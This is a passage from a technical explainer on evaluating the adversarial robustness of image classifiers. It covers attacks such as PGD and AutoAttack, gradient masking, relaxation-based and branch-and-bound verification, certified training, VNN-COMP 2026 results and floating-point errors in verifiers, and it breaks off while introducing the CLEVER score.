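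As in the small network, the cause was that the attack had followed the gradient to a label change that was not the nearest. When Carlini and colleagues started the attack slightly closer to the exact solution, it found that solution. Taking small random steps before the attack didn't help much. If the attack did badly for one target label, it often did badly for the same image's other target labels, so taking the shortest of the nine distances would not necessarily correct the error.

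The attack was better at comparing the two networks. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both, adversarial training raised the mean attack distance from 0.042 to 0.18 and the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, both by a factor of a little over four. An attack that overstates all distances by a similar percentage can still show which network is more robust, but nothing guarantees that its errors will be similar.

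Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a much larger comparison, with more than 2,200 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nine small networks per dataset. They ran six attacks plus random noise on every image and kept the closest adversarial example. They computed the exact L-infinity distances with a mixed-integer solver. The shortest attack distance exceeded the exact distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10.

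Errors of this size have little effect on the estimated frequency. If ε = 20 and every distance is overstated by 4%, only inputs with ρ between about 19.2 and 20 would wrongly appear outside the budget.

Marro and Lombardi also found that a linear function of the attack distance predicted the exact distance very well, and they suggested using it to correct the overestimate. The corrected distance may be more accurate, but it is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. Fitting the function also requires exact distances, which are unavailable for large networks.

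These results may overstate how well the attacks do on other networks. The largest network tested had about 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 networks classified only 32% to 56% of unperturbed images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the cases the solver didn't finish, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, and the attacks may have done worse on those. The error can be enormous for larger networks, as the search of many linear regions showed on an adversarially trained MNIST network.

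### Gradient masking

A gradient attack can fail completely if the gradient gives it no useful direction. This problem, called gradient masking, can make a fragile network look robust.

One cause is cross-entropy, the loss PGD usually uses. It equals −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores. The weight is p − 1 for the correct class and the assigned probability for each other class. If p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, all the weights become 0, and so does the gradient.

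We can produce this effect in the small network by multiplying both scores by 100. The margin at (0, 0) rises from 4 to 400, and the probability of B falls to about 10^−174, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 0. PGD with cross-entropy then can't move from (0, 0), whatever the budget. The scaling changes no labels, so ρ is still 1.5.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. An improved version of PGD with cross-entropy reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. With a new loss and five random starts, the same algorithm reduced it to 44.50%. This loss divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it. Dividing the network's scores by a large constant also made ordinary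 PGD with cross-entropy much more effective.

Atzmon and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%, so they had not been misled, but other published figures were far too high. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each of four attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of 8/255 or 0.031. The first two attacks use the improved PGD, each with one of the two losses, and the second also targets nine wrong classes in turn. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack makes random changes without using gradients.

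| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | New loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
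| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

For the network by Pang and colleagues, stronger attacks reduced the reported 31.4% to zero. For the one by Xiao and colleagues, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack did better than every gradient attack. Square Attack's advantage is a typical sign of gradient masking, because an attack that can use the gradient should normally beat one that can't.

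Masking doesn't require a special defence. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that as training continued long after the test loss reached its minimum, inputs that were not close to a label change became increasingly likely to have tiny gradients. In many cases the computed gradient was exactly 0.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein combined the four attacks in the table into AutoAttack, which counts an input as a failure if any of them succeeds. AutoAttack needs no adjustment for each new network, partly because its version of PGD sets the step size automatically. The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of the recent steps have increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, the attack halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

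Different attacks succeed on different inputs, so the combined result can be lower than any single attack's, as it is for three of the four networks above. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks, mostly from recent publications. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

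AutoAttack's result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it can be tight. For one of the MNIST networks, AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 93.96% at ε = 0.3, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the bound is at most 0.64 percentage points above the true value for the test set. Its developers trained this network to make such proofs possible, and most networks have no comparable guarantee.

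The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *RobustBench* (2020) describes more than 120 evaluations, and the leaderboard also accepts results from better attacks or attacks designed for a particular defence. The leaderboard shows two figures for each network, the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

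RobustBench was still the usual reference for comparing robust networks in 2026. For CIFAR-10, it follows Croce and Hein in using all 10,000 test images. Progress has been slow by the field's standards. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks in 2026, mostly from RobustBench, and the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 67.8%. They used 1,000 images per network, so this figure is less precise than those on RobustBench.

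### The shortest distance from a pool of attacks

The natural way to combine minimum-norm attacks is to keep the shortest distance found for each input. Every attack gives an upper bound, so the shortest distance is also an upper bound. Suppose two attacks, P and Q, give the following distances for the five inputs from the first section.

| | Distances | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 5, 8, 24, 25, 60 | 92.7% |
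| Attack Q | 4, 10, 16, 30, 44 | 94.3% |
| Shortest from P and Q | 4, 8, 16, 25, 44 | 100% |
| True ρ | 3, 8, 15, 25, 40 | (unknown in practice) |

The optimality figures use a measure from Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*. It starts from the robustness-perturbation curve, which shows the robust accuracy that remains at each ε. A stronger attack gives a lower curve. If a is the accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the pool's shortest distances bring robust accuracy to 0, then

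optimality = (a·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a·ε₀ − area under the pool's curve),

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. The area under a curve is simply the mean distance, counting misclassified inputs as 0 and any distance above ε₀ as ε₀.

In the example, all five inputs are correctly classified and ε₀ is 44. The pool's mean distance is 97/5 = 19.4. For attack P, the distance of 60 is capped at 44 and the mean is 21.2, so its optimality is (44 − 21.2)/(44 − 19.4) = 92.7%. The pool always scores 100%, even though it overstates three of the five true distances in this example. Optimality therefore measures how close an attack comes to the best result in the pool, but not how close the pool comes to ρ.

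Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 queries per image and counting each calculation of the scores or the gradient as one query. The best attack for L-infinity distances on CIFAR-10 was a version of AutoAttack's PGD that targets specific classes, with an average optimality of 97.6% over five networks. One implementation of DeepFool reached only 46.8%. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed closer adversarial examples that others found.

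Two implementations of the same attack can also give very different results. For L1 distances on CIFAR-10, the improved PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in another library. That library used five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the query limit before the attack could try smaller budgets. For L-infinity distances on ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% with cross-entropy, while another library's version scored 97% with the newer loss. An evaluation that names only the attack therefore omits details that can change the result substantially.

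### Dividing a query budget among attacks

Running a whole pool on every image takes a lot of computation, and some attacks add almost nothing to the others. Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a limited number of queries. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm methods, which they also ran from random starts and with specific target classes. They call the pool's curve of shortest distances the attack frontier.

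Their procedure is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each attack, consider raising its allocation to a higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. Calculate how much each option would raise the average optimality of the combined attacks, and divide by the number of extra queries.
4. Choose the option with the highest gain per query and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing improves the result.

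For example, a gain of 0.6 percentage points for 200 queries is better than a gain of 1 point for 500. Scionis and colleagues made these choices on 17 networks and stored the combinations for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They then tested them on 13 other networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Average optimality was almost the same on these 13 as on the first 17, so the choices were not specific to the networks used to make them.

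The table shows on how many of the 13 networks the 12,000-query combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Distance | Optimality over the whole curve | Robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual ε |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 13 |
| L-infinity | 10 | 5 |

The advantage is clearest for L2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 20.3% at ε = 3, and the new combination reduced it to 15.5%. AutoAttack's estimate for those 1,000 images was therefore at least 4.8 percentage points too high.

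For L-infinity distances at the usual ε, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by 0.2 percentage points on average. It also used fewer queries, at most 6,691 per image on any of the 13 networks, so it is the better choice for estimating the frequency at that one ε. The new combinations are more useful for estimating severity or the whole curve, which AutoAttack can provide only through repeated runs. Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten values of ε and draw straight lines between the results, so small differences in optimality may partly reflect this approximation.

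The 12,000-query combinations reached an optimality of 99% or more on most networks, which means they came close to the full pool's result. That result may still be far from ρ, because all the attacks in the pool follow gradients and masking could make them all fail at once. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding attacks that don't need gradients.

### Comparing networks over the whole curve

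Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank networks at ten values of ε. For L2 distances, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking over this range. Some movement is unavoidable, because the ranking depends mainly on ordinary accuracy when ε is tiny, and nearly all networks fail when ε is very large.

But some reversals are substantial. At ε = 0.5, a network trained only against L-infinity changes had 71.1% robust accuracy, compared with 58.9% for one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together. At larger budgets, the network trained against all three was more robust.

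To avoid choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues propose a "defense optimality index". They take the longest attack distance across the networks for each image, then divide a network's area under the curve by the area under the curve for these longest distances. Because the areas cover every distance in the sample, the index equals the network's mean attack distance divided by the mean of the longest distances. It therefore ranks networks in the same order as the plain mean distance, with misclassified inputs counted as 0, and is just as sensitive to a few very large distances. In the L2 example, the index is 60.4% for the second network and 59.5% for the first, so it does not reflect the first network's large advantage at ε = 0.5.

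The curves can also save computation in comparing a new network with an established one. More queries can only lower a network's curve. If the new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established network's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues reject the new network without running the other 8,000 queries. This is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the new network is less robust, because the established network's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack could lower it.

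## Proving a safe distance with relaxations and branching

Failed attacks can't prove that an input is robust, and exact methods often take too long. A relaxation can often provide a proof faster because it replaces the set of outputs that the network can produce for inputs within distance ε of the original with a larger, simpler set. If every output in the larger set gives the original label, the network gives that label to every input within ε, so ε is a lower bound on ρ.

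If the larger set includes an output with a different label, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce that output. The evaluator can then try a smaller ε, using binary search to find the largest ε for which the proof works.

### Interval propagation

The simplest relaxation calculates a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every unit, one layer at a time. Suppose a unit's input is z = b + w1·h1 + … + wn·hn, and each hi lies between li and ui. The smallest possible z takes li where the weight is positive and ui where it is negative:

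l = b + (sum of wi·li over positive wi) + (sum of wi·ui over negative wi).

Swapping li and ui gives the upper limit. A ReLU then turns the limits l and u into max{l, 0} and max{u, 0}.

In the small network, with ε of at least 0.5, z1 lies between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε, and z2 between −1 − 2ε and −1 + 2ε. So h1 is at most 1 + 2ε and h2 is at most 2ε − 1, which gives

g ≥ 5 − (1 + 2ε) − 2·(2ε − 1) = 6 − 6ε.

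This is positive as long as ε is below 1, so interval propagation proves a safe distance of 1.0, while the true distance is 1.5. The bound is too low because it combines the largest h1, which occurs at (ε, ε), with the largest h2, which occurs at (ε, −ε), and no single input produces both.

Interval propagation takes only about as long as running the network twice, but in a deep network each layer starts from limits that are already too wide and widens them further.

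### Linear relaxation

An interval ignores the connection between a unit's input and its output. A linear relaxation keeps part of it. If l is negative and u is positive, the output h of a ReLU with input z satisfies

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

These three lines form a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). With l = −1 and u = 1, for example, it is h ≤ (z + 1)/2, which allows an output of up to 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. If l and u have the same sign, the unit can't switch and needs no relaxation.

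For the small network, the upper lines are

h1 ≤ (1 + 2ε)·(x1 + x2 + 2ε)/(4ε)

h2 ≤ (2ε − 1)·(x1 − x2 + 2ε)/(4ε).

Putting these into g = 5 − h1 − 2·h2 gives a linear function of x1 and x2. For ε between 0.5 and 1.5, its smallest value within the square is 5 − 4ε, at the corner (ε, ε). The relaxation therefore proves a safe distance of 1.25.

At ε = 1.25, the upper line allows h2 = 0.75 at that corner, which lowers g to 0. The real h2 there is 0 and the real margin is 1.5.

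In a deeper network, the triangles can be used only after calculating limits l and u for the units of every layer. Solving two linear programs per unit gives the most precise limits, but this can mean solving millions of programs. Faster methods keep only one upper and one lower line for each unit. They work backward from the margin, replacing each unit's output with one of its lines, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. For L layers of n units, calculating all the limits this way takes on the order of L²·n³ multiplications, compared with L·n² for intervals. With five layers of 1,000 units, that is thousands of times more work, though it runs well on graphics processors.

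The upper line is fixed, but the lower line can be h ≥ α·z for any α from 0 to 1. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) shows that several published methods differ mainly in their choice of α. Fast-Lin uses the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), while CROWN chooses α separately for each unit. The choice matters only for units that raise the margin when their output grows, and the small network has no such units.

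### Branch and bound

A relaxation loses precision only at units that might switch. Branching removes this loss at one unit by splitting the problem into two pieces, one where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. In each piece the unit is linear and needs no triangle.

Suppose we want to prove that the small network's label doesn't change within ε = 1.4. The linear relaxation gives g ≥ 5 − 5.6 = −0.6, which isn't enough to prove this, so we split on the second unit. The piece where that unit is active remains unproved, so we split that piece on the first unit.

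| Piece | Lower bound on g | Value at ε = 1.4 | Proved up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 5 − 4ε | −0.6 | 1.25 |
| h2 inactive | 4 − 2ε | 1.2 | 2 |
| h2 active | 6.5 − 5ε | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| h2 active, h1 active | 6 − 4ε | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| h2 active, h1 inactive | 9 − 4ε | 3.4 | 2.25 |

After the first split, the proved distance for the whole square rises from 1.25 to 1.3, the smaller of 2 and 1.3. After the second split, it rises to 1.5, the exact value of ρ. We never have to split the piece where h2 is inactive, because the first bound proves it safe.

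This procedure is called branch and bound. Each split adds a piece to check, but the new pieces have tighter relaxations than the one they came from. If every unit that might switch is fixed, the bounds are exact, so a verifier that keeps splitting eventually finds either a proof or an adversarial example. In the worst case it has to check every activation pattern, as expected for an NP-complete problem. It saves time when it can prove large pieces safe after only a few splits.

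The order of the splits matters. If we split on the first unit instead, the piece where h1 is active still has the bound 5 − 4ε, and the proved distance stays at 1.25. Verifiers therefore need a good rule for choosing which unit to split next. For networks with few inputs, they can also split the input region into smaller boxes.

Recalculating the limits within a piece can also help. Where h2 is active, x1 − x2 is at least 1, so z1's upper limit falls from 1 + 2ε to 2ε and its lower limit rises from 1 − 2ε to 2 − 2ε. With these limits, the bound for the piece improves from 6.5 − 5ε to 7 − 5ε, and the first split alone proves 1.4 instead of 1.3. The developers of the verifier α,β-CROWN added a step of this kind in 2025. They report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that it can cut total running time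 by more than half on one type of control problem.

### How α,β-CROWN combines the two

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce its developers' account of how it works. It calculates linear bounds on a graphics processor and combines them with branch and bound. The α in its name stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which it adjusts by gradient ascent to make the bound as high as possible. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof doesn't depend on finding the best one.

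The β stands for multipliers that add each split's conditions to the fast calculation. In the last piece in the table, g = 7 − 2·x1 + 2·x2. Its minimum over the whole square is 7 − 4ε, which proves the piece safe only up to 1.75. But the first unit is inactive in this piece, so x1 + x2 + 1 ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, adding β·(x1 + x2 + 1) to g can't increase it within the piece, so the minimum of the sum is still a valid lower bound on g. With β = 2, the sum is 9 + 4·x2, and its minimum over the square is 9 − 4ε, which proves the piece safe up to the exact value of 2.25.

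For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use mixed-integer programming, with its own limits for the units.

### The limit on treating units separately

After researchers had spent several years improving linear relaxations, Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of methods can't do better than the linear program that uses the triangle for every ReLU. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It also applies to methods that work with the dual problem, in which the verifier maximises over multipliers instead of minimising over inputs.

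They tested how much the barrier matters in practice by solving the best linear program exactly, including the programs that compute each hidden unit's limits. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives the error rate under attack for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, and the relaxations give upper bounds. The mixed-integer solver had an hour per problem and sometimes ran out of time, so its result is a range.

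| Training | ε | Attack | Mixed-integer solver | Best linear program | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best linear program gives a result about 10 percentage points lower than the fast method's, but still at least 27 points above the true error. Even the best possible method in this family would therefore make the network look far more fragile than it is.

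Distances show the same problem. On ten MNIST images, the proved safe distances for conventionally and adversarially trained networks were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances to adversarial examples found by PGD. Some of this gap may exist because PGD missed closer adversarial examples. But on the small networks where Carlini and colleagues could compare attack distances with exact ones, the average error was only slightly over 10%, so the relaxation probably causes most of the gap.

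### Constraints that pass the barrier

The triangles for the small network allow h1 = 3.5 and h2 = 0.75 at ε = 1.25, so h1 + 2·h2 can reach 5. A constraint on both units at once can exclude this combination. The sum h1 + 2·h2 is a convex function of the inputs, so it is largest at a corner of the square. For ε of at least 1, the largest value is at (ε, −ε), which gives

h1 + 2·h2 ≤ 4ε − 1.

With this constraint, g is at least 6 − 4ε, so the proved distance is 1.5 without branching. Finding the constraint was easy because a square has only four corners. A CIFAR-10 input region has 2^3072 corners, so practical methods use small groups of units and constraints that are easier to compute.

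*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one ReLU at a time, but with a tighter relaxation than the triangle. The triangle depends on the unit's inputs only through their weighted sum z, and a constraint that uses the inputs individually can be tighter. In the small network, x1 is at most ε, so h1 can't exceed ε + x2 + 1. For the same reason, h2 can't exceed (2ε − 1)·(ε − x2)/(2ε). Together, these two constraints also prove 1.5. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm based on tighter constraints of this kind proved more than the best possible algorithm limited to triangles.

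Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that joint constraints can't give exact bounds for every network, even if they describe all the units of each layer as tightly as a convex set can. In one of their examples, the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the first hidden layer has two units, with outputs u1 and u2. The rest of the network uses another layer of ReLUs to compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|.

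The network's smallest output is 1. Its first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1), where the network's output would be 0. Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint, so a relaxation that handles one layer at a time can't prove a lower bound above 0. If we subtract 0.5 from the output and use the result as a margin, the label never changes, but no relaxation of this kind can prove it.

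Mao and colleagues extend the result to constraints that cover any fixed number of consecutive layers, and show that the error can be arbitrarily large. The verifier can get exact bounds by dividing the input region into suitable convex pieces, or by rewriting the network with additional ReLUs that don't change its output. Joint constraints can need fewer pieces than triangles, but they take much longer to solve. They complement branching rather than replace it. α,β-CROWN similarly adds constraints, called cutting planes, to its branch and bound.

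### Training networks for certification

Salman and colleagues found much tighter bounds for the network with certified training. Certified training uses a relaxation to calculate an upper bound on the worst-case loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. Training can lower the bound by making the network more robust or by making the relaxation more precise. Reducing the number of units that might switch makes the relaxation more precise. The small certified network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had far fewer such units than an adversarially trained network of the same design.

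A loose relaxation can still be useful for training. Salman and colleagues cite Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks with interval propagation and achieved the best verified accuracy at the time. Interval propagation usually gives poor bounds, but this training produced networks whose robustness could be proved.

The restriction lowers accuracy, and Mao and colleagues cite a theoretical result that suggests why. No ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation, so a network that must have tight bounds may be unable to compute some useful functions.

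The 2026 competition included six networks proposed by Konstantin Kaulen, who describes them as state of the art in certified training. Their training method, MTL-IBP, combines a loss from an attack with a loss from interval propagation. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy without attack | Proved correct within ε | Undecided |
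|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 8/255, certified training greatly reduces accuracy. The adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues classifies 87.1% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, about 30 percentage points more than these two certified networks. The networks have different designs, so training may not explain the whole difference. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network to 44.0%, and its true robust accuracy may be lower. The standard-width certified network's robust accuracy is at most 36.8%, even if every undecided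 image is robust. The certified network is therefore probably less robust as well as less accurate, but most of its robustness is proven. At 2/255, certified training reduces accuracy much less.

A network with a lower proved percentage can still be more robust. In the first two rows, the wide network's robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the other's between 66.0% and 72.6%, so either could be the more robust one.

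### Where verifiers stood in 2026

The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 ran thirteen tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consisted of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. The people who proposed a benchmark chose its time limits, such as 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier and 100 seconds for CIFAR-100 images, and these normally totalled at most six hours per benchmark. A tool received 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for an undecided instance, and −150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

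The table shows five of the tools on the main track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances.

| Tool | Place | Score | Instances solved | Answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 46.0% | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. Vibecheck is new. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came within 3% of the winner's score. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then linear bounds, without any branching. It solved about half as many instances as α,β-CROWN, so slightly more than half of the winner's results were beyond it.

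Verification of small networks has become much faster. When Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on collision-avoidance networks, verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three later tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 186 instances on the same networks within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The overall figure of 93.8% is too high for image classifiers. Almost a third of the instances come from the small sentence classifiers, where α,β-CROWN solved everything. Of the 209 instances it failed to solve, 199 come from six image benchmarks. It solved 77.5% of the instances in those six benchmarks combined.

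| Image benchmark | Networks | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Residual, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | Residual, 3.6 million parameters | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CORA | Fully connected, seven layers of 250 units | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | Binarised, 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 95.6% | 80.0% |
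| Certified training | The six networks above | (new) | 63.3% |

Small differences between the years mean little, because the instances and the rules for counterexamples can change, but the improvement on CIFAR-100 is large enough to suggest real progress. A high percentage of solved instances doesn't always mean many proofs. On the traffic signs, every instance solved in either year had a counterexample, so no tool proved robustness.

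These percentages also don't describe a typical test set. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed images that simple linear bounds could verify. For the certified networks, Kaulen deliberately included images on which α,β-CROWN had run out of time. Of those 60 instances, 21 were not solved by any tool, although only 5% of the images in the full test sets had remained undecided.

Even very large networks can sometimes be verified. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. However, some of these instances allow changes to only one pixel, so proving them is little evidence that the network can be verified at the usual perturbation budgets.

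The competition counts a proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's proposers had already removed images on which a strong attack succeeded, so few counterexamples were likely to exist or be found. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this result alone doesn't show that its proofs are valid.

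### Wrong verdicts from rounding

Most verifiers don't account for rounding, so their results can be wrong. In single precision, 10^8 + 1 rounds to 10^8, so (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, while (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore calculate different scores, and they can assign different labels if the top two scores are almost tied. The verifier's own calculations also contain rounding errors.

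Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate robustness claims. They found adversarial examples within the supposedly safe distance of inputs that a complete verifier had declared robust. They also built networks that made another verifier give wrong results. For a typical input, rounding matters only if the label changes extremely close to the edge of the budget, so it should have little effect on an estimated frequency. But someone who looks for inputs where rounding matters can find them, which is a problem if safety depends on the proof.

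The VNN-COMP 2025 organisers found that some counterexamples worked on one type of hardware and failed on another. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it missed the required output by at most 10^−6. Excluding SobolBox, a tool that bases its claims on sampling, the number of answers marked wrong rose from 7 without the tolerance to 58 with it.

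On CIFAR-100, Kaulen and colleagues list 190 proofs by the tool NNV and 29 counterexamples by α,β-CROWN for the same 200 instances, so the two tools must contradict each other on at least 19. Neither tool lost points when scored without the tolerance, but 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong with it. Rounding may not be the only cause of these contradictions, because one of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees.

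A tolerance that allows inputs slightly outside the budget can also make a true property false. In 2026, the organisers therefore required every counterexample to stay exactly within the budget, and recalculated its output with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample overrules other tools' proofs. If it falls short of a violation by no more than 10^−4, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't overrule a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary still depend on the software and hardware.

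Benchmarks with known answers can reveal wrong verdicts, whatever their cause. One contains networks that encode 100 logic formulas, half of which have a solution. Another, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks have difficulty finding. In 2025, NeuralSAT and CORA together reported 30 proofs on SoundnessBench, and the organisers rejected all 30 after allowing the small tolerance.

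Verifiers can avoid rounding problems by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval between them always contains the true value. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on CPUs, but they don't say the same for GPUs. A simpler precaution is to accept a proof only if the margin's lower bound exceeds a safe estimate of the total rounding error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* verifies the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. The VNN-COMP organisers want to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

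## Estimates from random sampling and cheap proxies

Complete verifiers are too slow for many large classifiers, and a fast relaxation may certify only a small fraction of the true distance. Methods that need less computation sample random points near an input or compute the classifier's margin there. They run on almost any network, but most of them estimate ρ without bounding it, and some measure a different quantity.

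### Dividing the margin by the steepest slope

If the margin is 4 and can't fall by more than 4 per unit of distance, the label can't change within a distance of 1. To use this idea, we need a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for any two points x and y in the region we search. If g is the margin, then g(x + δ) is at least g(x) − L·‖δ‖, which stays positive as long as the change δ is smaller than g(x)/L. This quotient is a lower bound on ρ. With more than two classes, we calculate it separately for each other class and take the smallest result.

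The best possible L is the largest gradient norm in the region. For L-infinity distances, the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as in DeepFool's step. In the small network, the norm is 2 where only the first unit is active, 4 where the second unit is active, and 0 where neither is. The true local constant around (0, 0) is therefore 4, and the bound is 4/4 = 1.0.

If L is valid only within distance R of the input, the proof applies only within that distance, so the bound is the smaller of g(x)/L and R. With R = 0.4, for example, the second unit never becomes active and L is only 2. Then g(x)/L is 2, but the bound is 0.4.

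The bound of 1.0 is below the true distance of 1.5 because it assumes the margin falls at the steepest rate from the start. On the way to the nearest label change at (1.5, −1.5), the margin stays at 4 for the first 0.5 units and then falls by 4 per unit.

A quicker method multiplies one norm per layer. In the small network, a change of ε can move each hidden unit by up to 2ε, and the output weights of 1 and 2 add up to 3. The product is therefore 2 × 3 = 6, and the bound is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. This calculation assumes that one change can raise both hidden units by 2ε, but the first responds most strongly to (ε, ε) and the second to (ε, −ε). The error from this assumption can grow with every layer.

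Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, cite proofs that computing a deep network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard and that no efficient algorithm exists for computing the local Lipschitz constant.

### CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate the local constant from random samples. Their score, CLEVER, works as follows for one other class:

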